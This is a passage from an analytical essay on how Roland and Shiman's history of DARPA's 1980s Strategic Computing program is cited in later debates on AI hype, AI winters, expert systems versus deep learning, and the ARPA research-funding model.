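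The comparison does not settle the matter, though. The historians compare the two countries' results but not how they ran their programs, so the Japanese may have had serious management problems too. The two efforts were also not independent, since both relied heavily on software that reasons from knowledge people have written down, and the planners of both expected parallel computers to make that software powerful. Their shared failure is evidence against that approach in the 1980s, but it does not show whether a program based on a different kind of AI would have achieved more.

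## How the book is used in debates about AI booms and public AI programs

Most people who bring up the Strategic Computing program today do so in current debates, such as whether AI is overhyped or how governments should pay for research. Only some of them mention Roland and Shiman's book.

### A warning about hype

In *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, Emma Salisbury (2020) uses the program to warn the US Defense Department not to over-promise and under-deliver on grand AI projects. Salisbury, then a doctoral student in London working on American defense research, acknowledges that the work on speech and language succeeded and writes that "we do not make scientific progress by aiming low." But she doubts that such successes justify the cost when the program fell so far short of its goals.

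Salisbury never names the book in her text, but her wording is often close to the book's. Her statement that the program "self-consciously set out to advance an entire research front" matches a library catalogue's description of Roland and Shiman's book. Her account of how DARPA's second plan moved machine intelligence under the heading of "software" follows a passage in the book almost phrase by phrase. A web article can credit a source with a link, so the omission does not show that she meant to hide anything. But because of the overlap, her article does not count as independent confirmation of the book.

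She judges the money more harshly than the historians do, and like them she gives no comparative figures. She also writes that the program's AI goals had disappeared entirely by 1990. The goal of general machine intelligence was gone by then, but according to Roland and Shiman, computer vision and speech were still two of the program's five technology areas that spring (p. 307).

The harder problem with Salisbury's advice is that DARPA had good reasons to over-promise. She explains that Congress made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, and that the program was competing with other large projects such as missile defense. Congress had also been warned. She quotes Severo Ornstein and his co-authors, who in 1984 described the program as a mixture of "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and exaggeration. An agency that took her advice might lose money to one that ignored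 it. The historians' proposal for a compulsory post-mortem is at least meant to change that incentive.

The computing historian Thomas Haigh calls the book fascinating in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 column in *Communications of the ACM*. He quotes its statement that DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet." The column is about AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell after AI disappointed people. Haigh argues that the winter many histories place in the 1970s never happened, and that the one they place in the late 1980s lasted two decades.

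At least one AI researcher, Drew McDermott of Yale, anticipated the second AI winter. At a conference in 1984, he asked his colleagues to imagine that within five years the program "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll," Japan's project and every startup fail, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade this was happening just as McDermott had described.

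Haigh's own evidence points to the commercial market at least as much as to the program's failure as a cause of the AI winter. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to work out the parts each customer's order required, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, and many found that software meant to replace experts required them to hire new ones. Better management at DARPA would not have lowered those costs, so the industry might well have collapsed even if the program had gone smoothly.

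Colin Garvey, then a doctoral student in science and technology studies, cites the book in two notes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) and recommends it to readers. He argues that promises drove AI's first boom and threats drove its second. In the late 1950s the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Pentagon's research agency funded them and others generously, then cut back when the promised machines did not appear.

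Edward Feigenbaum, who had been Simon's student, tried a different approach. In October 1981 he gave a speech in Tokyo praising Japan's Fifth Generation project and calling for more international cooperation. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense, warning about the same project. Garvey adds that the budget for Strategic Computing inspired a still larger European program, Esprit, which received $1.5 billion over five years. This supplies some of the international context that Jonathan Bowen found lacking in the book.

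Garvey gives Feigenbaum more credit for Strategic Computing than the historians do. He relies partly on Feigenbaum's recollection that *The Fifth Generation* had "a huge influence" on getting the program started. The book probably helped sell the program to Congress, but it came out in 1983, a year after Robert Kahn wrote his first proposal.

Garvey also quotes a remark from the book (p. 94), made by someone at a conference on the program, that it was "already a success. We've got the money." He uses it to sum up how Western countries later judged their own projects. But the remark comes from the book's account of the program's launch, when there were no results to judge. It shows what at least one participant wanted from the program, not how anyone evaluated it a decade later. Garvey has a stronger case when he complains that American computer scientists called Japan's project a failure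 without holding their own to the same standard. DARPA's later budget requests didn't mention the program, which fits that complaint.

Garvey thought in 2018 that a similar arms race was starting between the United States and China, though he considered the Chinese threat more substantial because China's government had openly set out to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to the book, DARPA's director used Japan to win funding while privately thinking the Japanese were behind. An official's public alarm about a rival is therefore weak evidence that the rival is strong, though it is no evidence that the rival is weak.

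### Expert systems and deep learning

Gwern Branwen's *ARPA and SCI* uses the book to argue that the last AI winter is a misleading comparison, though people who expect another winter often cite it. It argues that deep learning, unlike expert systems, can make use of more computing power. Deep learning trains neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by people.

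A neural network learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit the training examples. With more computing power, researchers can train a bigger network or use more examples, and they can split the work among many processors. Branwen points to experiments in which Facebook and Google trained image-recognition networks on hundreds of millions of pictures or more. The networks kept improving at their original task, and what they had learned carried over better to other tasks.

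The Cyc project provides a rough check on the first half of this argument. The AI researcher Doug Lenat started it in the 1980s to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. Haigh reports that Cyc has grown to 30 million rules, a thousand times as many as DARPA planned for its largest expert systems, and that Lenat's grand vision never materialized. Cyc's rules differ in kind from an expert system's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that writing many more rules would not have saved the program.

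Branwen also disputes a lesson that Saul Amarel drew from running DARPA's computing office. Amarel noticed that vision software written for a vehicle would probably not work on an assembly line, and said there was "no single universal mechanism for problem solving." Branwen replies that neural networks come close to being one, since similar networks can pick out objects in an image or translate between languages. He adds that even poorly regarded self-driving car projects now handle the conditions that DARPA's land vehicle could not.

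The main argument has held up well. As Haigh notes, deep learning brought AI back to prominence in the 2010s, and people now use the term AI mainly for deep learning and generative systems, which produce text or images. Both greater computing power and better training methods contributed to this revival. Expert systems did not revive, even though computers kept getting faster.

Branwen wrote that deep learning struggled most with problems that call for rules and logical reasoning. That claim is now outdated, because systems built on deep learning write software and prove mathematical theorems, tasks that require a lot of both.

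Roland and Shiman wrote in 2002 that AI still could not do what the program had promised. That was true then but is now out of date. DARPA was right that AI needed far more computing power, but its plan does not look better in hindsight. Its AI layer depended on expert systems, and the later advances came from a method the program had largely passed over.

Most experts at the time overlooked neural networks, as DARPA did. Haigh notes that Patrick Winston's 1977 book, the most widely adopted early AI textbook, never mentioned them, and that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. This makes DARPA's choice of expert systems easier to forgive, but the plan was still flawed because it depended on the wrong method.

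The program would probably have missed its deadline even if it had chosen neural networks in 1983. Branwen cites Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, who explained that computers at the time were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and some technical details of the networks were wrong. Kahn's pyramid had layers for chips, computers and software, but none for collecting data on the scale neural networks needed.

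The best counterexample is speech recognition, which relied on statistics instead of hand-written rules. Charles Wayne, who managed this work from 1988, created a standard library of spoken sounds, and DARPA used it to test competing systems at annual meetings (p. 307). Shared data and regular public comparisons are now normal in AI research. Speech recognition was the most successful part of the program's AI work, but it was a small share of the plan, and the planners had their highest hopes for a general-purpose expert system.

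Branwen concludes that an agency like DARPA should "surf," meaning that it should spot technologies that are already starting to work and help them along. This advice is sensible but hard to apply without hindsight. In 1983 expert systems seemed to fit that description. They had a few working applications, new companies and coverage in textbooks, while neural networks looked like a dead end. A manager who followed Branwen's advice at the time could easily have made the same choice DARPA did.

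### Evidence on how to fund research

Economists and policy writers use the book differently, as a rare look inside an agency that other governments want to copy. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2018) describe the "ARPA model", named after DARPA's original name. In a passage that Branwen quotes, they define it by a flexible organization and by program directors with wide authority to design programs, choose projects and manage them actively. They think the model suits research with a practical mission, on technologies in the slow early stage before rapid improvement.

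Azoulay and colleagues cite the book directly and describe Roland and Shiman as the only academic researchers they know of who had internal access to DARPA's archives, although that access was far from complete. They draw on the book to argue that DARPA develops neglected military ideas as far as a working demonstration, and that its program managers act as "connectors" between researchers.

The second point describes the founders' aims for the program more accurately than its results. Roland and Shiman write that the parts of the program connected "haphazardly and incompletely" (p. 324), and that the turnover of managers was enough by itself to disrupt such an ambitious plan. Short terms and wide discretion for managers are central to the ARPA model, so the book is awkward evidence for that model.

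Roland and Shiman's book gives a reason to doubt that the ARPA model suits a long program whose parts must all fit together. Strategic Computing was unusual for DARPA in making each layer of work depend on the others, so a change of priorities in one place could strand researchers somewhere else. When projects are separate, a new manager who cancels one does limited damage. The book is therefore not strong evidence against the model in general, and it offers much less evidence about how the model performs on the independent projects for which DARPA is better known.

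The Good Science Project looks for more practical lessons in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, an account of the three military applications written with new ARPA-like agencies in mind. The account quotes Roland and Shiman at length. The clearest success it describes is the Navy's battle management work. Developers set up a test system in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to fix.

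Most of the Carnegie Mellon researchers working on a related system for ships had no security clearances, so they had to build their software with invented data and gave the Navy a new version twice a year. But the Navy had wanted the systems from the start and helped pay for them, while the Army put no money into the land vehicle's early development. The Good Science Project considers this difference in commitment important.

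The electronic assistant for pilots also had a committed customer, but it never reached a standard cockpit. The Air Force was enthusiastic about it and did most of the planning itself. The two lead contractors agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win a fighter contract. In a 1988 simulation, the assistant took 180 minutes to do calculations that a pilot would have needed within 30, and by 1991 it still could not recognize certain maneuvers. Unlike the Navy's planners, a pilot in combat could not wait more than an hour for an answer, so the difficulty of the task probably mattered at least as much as the customer's support.

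The Good Science Project still counts the pilot's assistant as a partial success because it showed researchers which technologies were missing. Two Air Force managers made a similar case in 1991, writing that the program "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design." Finding these gaps was one purpose of technology pull, and the information was surely useful. But if showing that nobody can build an application counts as success, almost no application can fail. Roland and Shiman ask whether the parts ended up in a system that someone could use, which is a stricter test and gives a funder more information.

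The most favorable recent reading comes from a task force of the Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for American computing researchers. In *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing*, Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) want their field to set goals as bold as the Moon landing or the Human Genome Project, and they offer the Strategic Computing program as an early example. They write that its challenges in driving, language and assistance for pilots "came to fruition in a variety of ways." They cite the book once, in a footnote beside the program's Wikipedia article, and do not mention that the program missed its main goal.

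People who present Strategic Computing as a model rely mostly on later programs for evidence of its success. They cite DARPA's vehicle and robot competitions, held between 2004 and 2015, and Apple's assistant Siri, which grew out of a DARPA project of the 2000s. Strategic Computing may have helped make these possible. But DARPA had to start again with new funding and methods, which weakens the case for treating the original program as a model.

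Regli and colleagues are much stricter with their own profession. They report that a 2003 conference set four grand challenges in computer security, and that a review twenty years later found none of them met, despite considerable progress. The same could be said of the Strategic Computing program. They also criticize challenges from a 2002 conference for lacking measures of progress, and they want future challenges to be measurable and "barely feasible." DARPA's 1983 plan would have passed both tests, because it was full of numbers and dates and its planners believed that new technology had just brought their goals within reach.

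*Strategic Computing* could help funders who set targets for AI research. In the program it describes, public demonstrations of an autonomous land vehicle crowded out the research that the vehicle's targets were supposed to encourage. At one stage the vehicle's obstacle-avoidance software worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. A funder who has read the book would still want measures of progress, but would worry about setting them before anyone knows which methods work.

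Elsewhere in their paper, Regli and colleagues observe that computing tends to advance slowly for years while people build separate tools, until the tools are good enough for someone to combine them in a way nobody had planned. This comes close to the book's advice to build a broad base of technology and leave integration to others. In the Strategic Computing program, by contrast, DARPA decided in 1983 what the parts would be, how they would fit together and roughly when.
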